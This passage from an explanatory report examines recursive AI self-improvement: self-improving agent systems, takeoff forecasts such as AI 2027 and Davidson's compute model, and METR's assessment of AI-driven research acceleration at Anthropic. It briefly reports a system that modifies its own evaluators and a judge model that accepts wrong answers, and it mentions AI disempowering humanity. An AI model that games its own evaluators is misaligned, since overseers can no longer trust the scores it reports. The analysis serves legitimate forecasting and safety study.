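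Those findings apply mainly to unchecked data. If a program runs the model's code or verifies its answer, it supplies information that the model didn't have, and the loop can continue as long as there are useful problems to solve. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply this to AI development in *Frontis-MA1*. They built a collection of machine-learning engineering tasks and trained a model on them, using feedback from running its code. If this approach succeeds, it improves the ability that self-improvement depends on.

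A second AI system can be an unreliable judge of a model's answers. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) describe an experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while the share that were correct stayed the same. Judges from other model families accepted some of the same wrong answers. A company that relied on these judges would have wrongly concluded that the model was steadily improving.

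### Whole research projects

An agent running an entire research project would choose the question, design and run the experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. Published systems do parts of this. AlphaEvolve produces only code, so people must work out why a discovery matters and write it up. *ResearchEVO* (2026) presents a system that covers everything from discovery to the finished paper, but demonstrates it on only two academic case studies and acknowledges that AlphaEvolve's results are larger in scale.

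The most practical version of self-improvement may be a narrower one, in which AI runs the experiments and people can still contribute ideas. According to the newsletter Turing Post, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks frontier companies are probably already automating experiments on smaller models and removing researchers from as much of the execution as they can. Yang and colleagues cite a public example, *autoresearch*, in which agents run experiments on training a small chat model with a single graphics chip.

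Small experiments are quick and easy to score, because the agent can train the model and measure the result. But the improvements may not carry over to large models, and agents can run out of good ideas, as they did in METR's NanoGPT experiment. The choice of research question is much harder to score, because the value of a new line of research may become clear only after years of follow-up work.

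### Chip design and chip production

Chip designers describe circuits in a specialised programming language. AlphaEvolve rewrote the description of part of an arithmetic circuit for Google's own AI chips (TPUs), removing unnecessary bits. The new circuit passed strict checks for correctness, and Google integrated it into an upcoming chip. Standard design software independently found the same saving at a later stage, which reduces the benefit of AlphaEvolve's change.

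By May 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to optimise the next generation of TPUs. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described one circuit as counterintuitive but so efficient that it went directly into the chip. Google DeepMind published no figures for how much faster or cheaper the chips became, so it is hard to say how much AI contributed.

AI has made less progress in chip production. Substrate, a semiconductor company, used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography software several times faster, which let it simulate larger parts of advanced chips. Better simulations could help a manufacturer make chips more cheaply, but someone still has to build the factory and its machines.

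Forethought divides self-improvement into software, chip-technology and chip-production loops, which makes it easier to compare the speed and scale of all these methods. Scaffolds, algorithms and training data belong to the software loop, which is the fastest because it needs no new chips.

A better chip design takes years to reach production and then helps only on new chips. Once production starts, the design can spread quickly. If the world's stock of AI computing power grows 3.3-fold in a year, about 70% of the year-end stock is new. Expanding chip production is slower still, since it needs new factories, equipment and power supplies. But it can continue after algorithms and chip designs have approached their limits, because additional factories can make more of the same chip until energy or materials run short.

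Gains in the three loops multiply. If algorithms became twice as efficient, chips twice as fast and the supply of chips twice as large, there would be eight times as much useful computation. A software loop that had slowed for lack of experiments could therefore speed up again when new chips arrived.

### Has any system really improved itself?

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which came out in May 2025, more than doubled its score and was still producing better agents after its 56th round. In November 2025, El Louadi wrote that no architecture had ever shown "sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement". The Darwin Gödel Machine's results contradict his further claim that every experiment designed to test the idea had produced modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off.

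El Louadi's main claim, that a loop of this kind is closer to ordinary optimisation than to the open-ended redesign Good had in mind, has held up better. It fairly describes AlphaEvolve and both the Darwin and Mendel systems. In published runs lasting days or weeks, they worked without human help for long stretches, but people had set up the problem and chosen the tests, the starting model and the search procedure.

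Some newer systems can change more of the self-improvement loop. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang) alters its evaluators as well as its agents. This makes it more open-ended but harder to assess, because a rising score might mean only that the evaluator has become more lenient.

The most important question for an intelligence explosion is whether a system gets better at making improvements, not just at its tasks. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent raises its score by 1 point in an early round and by 8 points in a later one. It may have become a better improver, or its code may have reached a state that any improver would find easier to improve. To tell which, researchers would have to give the early and late versions the same code to improve, with the same budget, and compare the results.

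Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies, most of them from 2026, that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Twenty-six claimed to have produced a better improver, and 23 of those reported some relevant comparison, but only four compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point on equal budgets. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed editor shows that letting the editor change was worthwhile over the whole run, but it doesn't test the editors from the same starting point, because by the later rounds they were working on different code.

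The studies often had more basic weaknesses too. Only 22% checked the results of two or more complete runs, and only 60% tested the finished system on tasks that had not been used to select it. Without such a test, a system can appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a loop tries 99 useless changes and keeps any that beats the current best score. Chen and colleagues calculate that it will keep about four of them on average because the scores are noisy, and its recorded score will rise each time.

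The true figures may be worse. An AI assistant did most of the coding for the audit, and it made considerably more mistakes than the human who independently checked a random sample. In that human-checked sample, only 14% of the self-improvement studies had tested repeated runs and 45% had used fresh tasks. The organisers of a workshop on recursive self-improvement at ICLR (2026), a machine-learning conference, had already written that the field had plenty of ambition but lacked principled methods and evaluations. The field does attract interest, since ICLR's *Accepted Papers* (2026) lists 110 papers from the workshop.

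The sceptics are therefore right that nobody has publicly demonstrated self-improvement that is sustained, open-ended and autonomous all at once. But this is weaker evidence against the scenario than it appears, because few researchers have tested whether a self-improving system gets better at making improvements. For scaffolds, the test is affordable. A complete run of the Mendel Gödel Machine took about 40 hours on eight graphics chips. Having its first and last agents improve copies of the same program, each with as much compute as a full run, would take about 80 hours before any repeats. For frontier models, two generations would each have to develop a successor from the same starting point, which only a few companies could afford.

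## What takeoff models specify and what they leave out

Until someone runs such experiments on frontier models, forecasts of takeoff have to rely on theory and arithmetic. Critics often complain that no detailed technical model of takeoff exists. They could mean that nobody has an engineering design for a superintelligence, that nobody has quantified the transition, or that nobody has shown the numbers to be reliable.

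Nobody has a design for superintelligence, but developers don't design the abilities of today's systems either. They choose a network, some data and a training method, then test the result to find out what it can do. Anyone with a complete design would be most of the way to building the machine, so waiting for one would make a forecast much less useful. The lack of a design matters more if superintelligence needs an idea that nobody has had yet, because the steady improvement of present methods would then be a poor guide to when it arrives.

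Several groups have modeled the transition to superintelligence numerically, in considerable detail, but it is harder to judge how far to believe their numbers.

### Takeoff measured in computing power

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weights the tasks by their economic value in 2020 and admits that the 20% is fairly arbitrary. His unit is effective compute, which has three factors:

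effective compute = software efficiency × chip performance per dollar × dollars spent

His best guess is that the final system needs 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as the 20% system, though he considers anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. His evidence is loose. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation as training GPT-2, and he supposes that two more jumps of that size, a factor of about 90,000, might be enough. He also uses data suggesting that a 10% bigger brain adds about five IQ points and, "extrapolating heroically", infers that a brain ten times as big would add 120. That comparison suggests a factor of only about 100.

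The rest of the model calculates how fast the world would cross this gap. As AI takes over research tasks, people concentrate on those that remain, so automating half the tasks at least doubles research output. With plentiful AI labour, the gain could reach about eightfold before the tasks left to people limited it. With Davidson's best-guess settings, takeoff lasts about 12 years if AI does none of the research and about five if it helps. He then ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges, and the median takeoff lasted about three years. Takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

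The calculation assumes that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train AGI with the methods of 2020, and that better algorithms only reduce that amount. If present methods lack something essential, the amount is undefined and the calculation can't be done.

Davidson discusses the step from AGI to superintelligence only briefly. He guesses that it would take less than a year, because AGI would multiply software research effort more than tenfold when efficiency was already doubling about once a year. Most of the detail in his simulation therefore covers the period before AGI, while the self-improvement scenario is mainly about what happens afterward.

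The model's dates are outdated. Its median year for AGI was 2043, partly because Davidson deliberately assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double only every two and a half years. At the threefold yearly growth described earlier, it doubles in under eight months. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), updating the inputs moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The equations are the same, so the forecast depends heavily on the quality of the input data.

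Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) places a similar account of AI development within a model of the whole economy. Investment is an outcome of the model rather than an assumption, and expanding quickly costs extra. This lets users trace how automation raises output, which then pays for more chips and more automation. The AI Futures Project reports that AGI arrives in 2034 under GATE's median settings. It adds that neither Davidson nor the GATE team claims to model well what happens after AI research is fully automated.

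### The model behind "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, concentrated on that later period. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain that automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. The scenario was faster than most of its authors expected. One of them suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that it be treated as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, and Kokotajlo's own median had slipped to 2028 before publication.

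The takeoff calculation behind the scenario used a list of milestones, beginning with a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher and ending with superintelligence. For each gap between milestones, it combined a guess at how long human researchers would need to cross it alone with a simulation of how much AI help would shorten that time. A defender of the scenario, commenting at Interconnects, estimated that humans alone would need perhaps five years to get from the coder to the researcher. If AI made progress ten times as fast throughout, that would shrink to six months. Both the human-only times and the speed-ups were largely matters of judgement.

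In December 2025 the group replaced this with a model that divides AI research into coding and "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Once AI does all the coding, experiments are the bottleneck, so any lasting acceleration from software has to come mainly from better taste. This acceleration happens if taste improves fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

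In the AI 2027 model, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, while in the new model's median case, with taste as the only thing improving, each takes 1.2 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 19 months at the old ratio and 13 years at the new one. Takeoffs in the new model are faster than this because it also includes a growing supply of chips. The new ratio is also very uncertain. Doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and 17% are at least as explosive as the AI 2027 model.

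The table compares the headline durations. They don't measure the same thing, since Davidson's takeoff ends at AGI and the others end at superintelligence.

| Source | Takeoff runs from | Central duration | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's simulation | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 3 years | 0.8 to 12.5 years (middle 80%) |
| AI 2027 scenario | Full coding automation to superintelligence | About 1 year | A single story |
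| AI Futures Model, Eli Lifland's settings | Same | Over 3 years | 26% under 1 year, 43% under 3 |
| Lifland's overall judgement | Same | About 2 years | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 |

Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, forecasts a faster takeoff than the model does because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo's own median estimate in early 2026 was about one year.

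### Curves that supply the answer

The group originally estimated when takeoff would start by extrapolating METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. It preferred a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. It reasoned that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must at some point go to infinity.

A curve of this kind largely fixes the date in advance. Suppose the next doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon then reaches infinity in 60 months, whether it starts at one minute or one day. In the December model with Kokotajlo's settings, switching to an ordinary exponential delayed the forecast for full coding automation by five years, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of recent years brought it forward to 2030. Any of these choices was defensible,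 and the data available then were not enough to choose between them.

The AI 2027 model also contained mistakes, which its authors have described. It assumed that a lasting twofold speed-up in research would permanently double the growth rate of efficiency, with no allowance for ideas getting harder to find. A bug exaggerated how much AI would help before coding was fully automated. The model included research labour but not computing power for experiments, and one widely shared graph had a wrongly drawn curve. With Lifland's settings, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the old one had. About two of those years came from reducing the effect of early AI help, and another came from including experiments. The group says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did, which is a creditable admission but also means that the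 original forecast's precision had little support.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published a further revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, in August. They conceded that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at full automation. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

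Uplift has a clearer meaning than a time horizon, but the data are poor. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold uplift in April 2026, while Kokotajlo used an uplift of 1.04 from a METR study as something like a lower bound. With the same doubling time and endpoint, it takes 13 months to reach the endpoint from an uplift of 4 and 44 months from 1.04.

The August update also added the time needed to train a new model before its makers can benefit from better algorithms. This training time is part of what Ord calls generation time, and including it made very fast takeoffs less likely.

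### The forecast against events

People can check detailed forecasts against events. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that quantitative measures advanced at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. The best score on a version of the SWE-bench coding test was 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with a predicted 85%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. METR's time horizon was almost exactly on pace compared with a correct run of the original model, but advanced at only two-thirds of the pace shown in the faulty graph. Most of the scenario's qualitative statements also held up, though the AI Futures Project acknowledges that some were already true when it published them.

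By August their estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, but this isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure because the August update removed old predictions about benchmarks and computing power from the calculation. The update also listed some predictions that had clearly failed. China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and public concern about AI had not risen as predicted on their chosen survey measure.

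Three months later the group reversed its conclusion. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical pace and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

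The same scenario could be judged too fast in August and too slow in November because the August grades averaged many measures, while the November claim concerns only AI's contribution to research. That quantity is the most important in the model and the hardest to measure. It was among the furthest behind in August, but in a discussion at Second Thoughts, a reply from the AI 2027 side attributed its low grade mostly to the team's lower estimate of how much AI had been helping at the outset. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration as low as 1.3 times, which would make the model's error much smaller.

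A search for the cause of the error reached no firm conclusion. Among the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold acceleration, the median date for an AI that makes all human researchers obsolete was February 2027. Keeping only the matching simulations is a sensible way to learn from a surprise if the model's settings were wrong but its structure was right. If the structure was wrong, those simulations may have matched the new figure for the wrong reasons.

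Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches the opposite conclusion from different data. He reports that the length of real research tasks AI could do at an 80% success rate inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's chart implied. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark, and that real work is messier. Naam and METR could both be right, because his figures come from OpenAI and Google, while METR examined Anthropic and estimated progress on well-specified tasks.

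Events up to late 2026 test only what takeoff models predict about the lead-up to takeoff. There is no data yet on the stage in which AI systems outperform all human researchers, so this evidence neither validates nor refutes a takeoff model as a whole.

### No agreed measure of intelligence

A model of an intelligence explosion needs a quantity that grows explosively. Davidson uses the share of cognitive tasks that AI can automate, but he concedes that this share is hard to measure and that the set of tasks changes as the economy does. The share also can't exceed 100%, so it can't describe capabilities beyond human level.

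Effective compute has no such ceiling, but it isn't an independent measure, because researchers need a way to tell when two models are equally capable before they can say that efficiency has doubled. The August update acknowledges this problem. It shows progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it assumes that each tenfold rise in effective compute adds a constant number of points, set to match the current score and growth rate. The index therefore makes the output easier to read but isn't a separate check on it.

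The AI Futures Model defines superintelligence as a system whose lead over the best humans is at least twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Where this threshold falls depends on the scale used to measure ability. If the median professional scores 100 on a test and the best human scores 200, superintelligence begins at 400. If the gaps are measured between the logarithms of those scores, it begins at the equivalent of 800 on the original scale.

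Most of the economic models avoid the difficulty by modelling efficiency, which leaves what Ord calls the gap of "*actually modelling an intelligence explosion*". The AI Futures Model partly fills this gap by including research taste, which depends on how good the researchers are rather than how many there are. It estimates how fast taste improves from how quickly AI moved through the human range on various measures. There are no such measurements beyond the best human researcher, so the model has to assume that the trend continues.

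Other inputs are also extended beyond the data behind them. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameters come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Its rule of thumb is that a trend will last about as long as it already has, which for a series beginning in 2019 means a few more years, but some of its simulations run past 2050. Ord defends such models on the grounds that they can be useful over a limited range, and that a curve that fits only briefly may still cover an enormous rise in capability. That is a good reason to study them, but it gives no way to know beforehand where the range ends.

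### From AI research to everything else

The scenario needs systems that are good at far more than AI research. In the AI Futures Model, coding ability and research taste drive the process, and the milestones for general ability come from a conversion that its authors call "very rough". Cunningham and colleagues allow for an acceleration that stays narrow, and they note that two recent reviews of the economics largely set aside the difference between narrow and broad abilities.

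Ability is also different from power. Davidson lists what his framework can predict, such as economic growth of 30% a year or AI output greater than that of ten billion people. It can't predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception, or whether a misaligned system would kill everyone. He separately believes that AI able to replace all human thinking could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to, but none of his percentiles apply to that judgement.

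### How much a missing mechanism should count

One answer is that a vague model deserves less confidence, because an unspecified step can hide an obstacle. Early versions of the AI 2027 model left out diminishing returns, the need for experiments and the time to retrain a model, and adding each one made the forecast slower. Lifland was right to discount the early forecasts for unknown problems. When the old model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, he said 2030, and he later judged his own date the better one.

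The opposing answer is that people can forecast a process without knowing how it will work. Nobody in 1971 could have designed a 2014 chip, yet chip capacity kept doubling throughout that period. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", the framework that Davidson extended, took this approach to AI. Cotra compared the computing power available for training with the amount a brain might need, without saying how the resulting system would work. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that most of the report's disputed premises have held up, including the central role of computing power, but that its forecast of AGI in the 2050s was about twenty years too late.

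Unlike takeoff forecasts, the chip forecast measured something easy to count, and each new chip tested the trend again. The 1960 extrapolation that predicted an infinite world population by 2026 also lacked a mechanism, and it failed when the conditions behind the trend changed. Takeoff forecasts are by definition about a change in conditions, since AI would be replacing the researchers who produced the earlier trend.

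Mechanisms missing from a model can also make takeoff faster. The AI Futures Model omits automated chip factories, which would shorten a long takeoff, and in November 2026 research had apparently sped up sooner than expected. Brendan Halstead, one of the August forecasters, tried to allow for omissions that would lengthen takeoff as well as those that would shorten it. In a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum takeoff of six months to account for unknown steps that can't overlap. He also drew a maximum length at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, to account for faster hardware production. The numbers are guesses, but they widen the forecast in both directions, which is better than moving every date back by a fixed amount.

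How much the lack of a blueprint should lower confidence depends on the claim. It is a weak reason to doubt that AI will keep improving, because AI improved for years without one. It is a stronger reason to distrust any narrow estimate of how long takeoff would last, since the models' own ranges run from months to more than a decade. It counts most against the claim that superhuman AI research would lead to power over the world, because Davidson and the AI Futures Project offer beliefs and scenarios for that step but no tested equation.

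## How much AI was speeding up AI research by late 2026

Takeoff models depend heavily on a quantity that outsiders can't observe, the factor by which AI speeds up research inside an AI company. In August 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to estimate it, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI probably accounted for most of the difference. This is the best evidence so far on the scenario's second link, whether the gains compound. It isn't conclusive, because a company can speed up with AI's help and later slow down again.

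### METR's access and Anthropic's redactions

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also gave METR historical figures on algorithmic efficiency and its forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR worked only from records and interviews and never asked to try the unreleased models.

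METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. One METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

METR's full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, much the same information that Cunningham and colleagues had asked companies to publish. METR could state its main conclusions and say where they relied on hidden evidence, but it wrote that readers have to trust its judgement "much more than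 would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. Disclosure would do real harm if the details are as useful as he suggests. But Anthropic was also weeks away from selling shares to the public, and outsiders cannot check whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusion as well as METR believes. METR also has an interest in staying on good terms with the companies, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

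### How much faster

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before. For scale, Anthropic's fitted trend for its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 was about 13.6 points a year, and 1.9 times that is about 26.

| Estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
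| METR's main analysis, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same, under other assumptions | 1.1–2.9 |
| The same, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed moves the estimate to anywhere from 1.1, which would be almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

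METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier models' scores, which would make 1.9 too high. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does, which would make a comparison without them more informative.

The higher estimate also relies on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Without them, the acceleration could be a single jump by Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend line, about five months ahead of schedule. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above the line, but it was a weaker model than Mythos Preview, so its score didn't show the best Anthropic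 could do. The newer models make a lasting change more plausible, but three models in a few months are limited evidence.

METR's overall judgement of "about twice" also draws on the hidden evidence. Most of the staff who worked on the project hold this view, though the team disagreed. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true acceleration was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* presents this range as a confidence interval, but METR attached no probability to it.

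All these figures are for well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's caution that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Anthropic's models are also close to the top score on more and more of the tests, which makes further gains harder to measure.

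### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its team had not expected much acceleration. It reasoned that research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute, so other inputs would have to increase greatly to speed up overall progress (reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). If algorithms normally account for 46% of progress, the share Tadepalli used for METR's time horizon, and compute kept contributing at its old rate, algorithms had to improve about three times as fast to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast.

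Some of the speed-up may have come from causes other than AI. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the company's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, a guess it calls substantially uncertain. If progress was 1.9 times as fast overall, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast (80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72). The same calculation gives about 1.2 for an overall acceleration of 1.3, and 2.6 for an overall acceleration of 3.

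AI helped mostly as an assistant. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions could come soon. Anthropic had still not reached recursive self-improvement, which it defines as requiring full autonomy.

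### Why twelve times as productive can mean twice as fast

In October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Both figures come from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain isn't the company's gain. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size, framing and coarse answer options of a survey of how staff used Claude. It also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

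Even if the twelvefold figure were accurate, AI research as a whole might be only twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes 55% of the work of developing a model 12 times faster and the other 45% takes as long as before, the whole process only doubles in speed. The work that doesn't speed up would include training runs and large experiments. Some of the extra output also goes into ideas that don't work or that a colleague is already testing.

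People may also be reporting how much faster AI makes them, when what matters is how much more valuable it makes their work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked about both. The two can differ when AI changes what people choose to do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in minutes, when building it by hand would have taken days. That is a very large speed-up, but without AI the researcher might never have thought the display worth building.

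Counts of code don't rely on self-reports, but they raise the same problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' total output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, so the estimate would be lower if AI-written code is longer than it needs to be. Others at METR disagree with his modelling and his conclusion.

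The polls give a factor of 12, the code count gives a factor of eight, and Kwa's models give a researcher gain somewhere above two. Each measures something closer to the finished AI model than the one before it, so it makes sense that the numbers get smaller. Of the three, the factor of 12 is the furthest from measuring the rate of AI progress.

### Anthropic's account in August

Anthropic had published its own assessment in a risk report in August. According to Brinsa, the company acknowledged in the public version that AI was providing a substantial speed-up, but put it below twofold. It was less definite in the private version, where its central estimate was just below twofold. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed twofold.

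METR read the public and private versions of the report. Using figures from the private version, it calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

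The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these measurements, but it mattered because companies attach obligations to thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the November assessment, writing in a comment quoted by thezvi that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

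METR's two findings are compatible, because research can be going twice as fast while the models that help with it still can't do much harm alone. But the speedup could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so if a rule takes effect at exactly two, whoever chooses the analysis has a lot of influence over whether it applies.

### How much of the work AI leads

Companies also publish figures on how much of their research AI does. These are evidence on whether AI systems can do AI research, the first step in the scenario. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude had led.

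Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, projected from Anthropic's data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that this research could be close to fully automated by the end of that year. But the February and August figures alone fit very different paths. If February's share was 1%, a straight line through the two points reaches 51% in February 2027, while an S-shaped logistic curve reaches 92%.

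The share of the work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much it contributes to progress. METR found that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions by itself. Claude could still be leading a quarter of the work if that quarter is mainly routine engineering and well-defined experiments. The remaining tasks might then take the longest to automate, and they would limit the speed of everything else.

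OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

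Kirgis and colleagues, working outside the AI companies, tested agents on the harder part of the job in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. When Kirgis and colleagues reran one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

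Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and Anthropic has since trained stronger models. The original researchers may also have been demanding judges of work on their own questions. But the experiment tests whether an expert would accept the result of an open-ended project, which the companies' figures mostly leave out. In mid-2026 the agents could carry out such a project and still produce a result that an expert would reject. This fits METR's view of AI as a powerful assistant, and it leaves the first link only partly established.

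### Bottlenecks and the public trend

The third link is whether a bottleneck stops the loop. METR looked for limits on algorithms, training compute, computing power for experiments, and data, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) treats this finding as part of what makes METR's assessment important. But METR had low confidence in it, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, so it adds little to the unsettled debate over whether AI labour can substitute for experiments.

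The finding also covers only one year, so it would not reflect a constraint that takes effect in the second or third year of an acceleration. Such a constraint could determine whether the loop produced two years of extra progress or twenty.

Epoch AI's public data show no clear acceleration since September 2024. Its September 2026 figures, which cover released models from all developers, show the best score on its index rising by about 14 points a year over that period. This doesn't contradict METR's estimate, which covers one company and includes models that nobody outside it could test. A company that starts behind its rivals can double its own speed without speeding up progress at the overall frontier. But if the unreleased models are as strong as METR's data indicate, the public trend should steepen once Anthropic or its competitors release models of that quality, which makes the trend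 a useful check on the redacted evidence.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September before METR's assessment, Naam (2026) estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argues that progress gets harder as it goes, so keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and better AI may be needed just to avoid slowing down. He agrees that AI is already helping to improve AI, and he expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

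### Whether the loop could sustain itself

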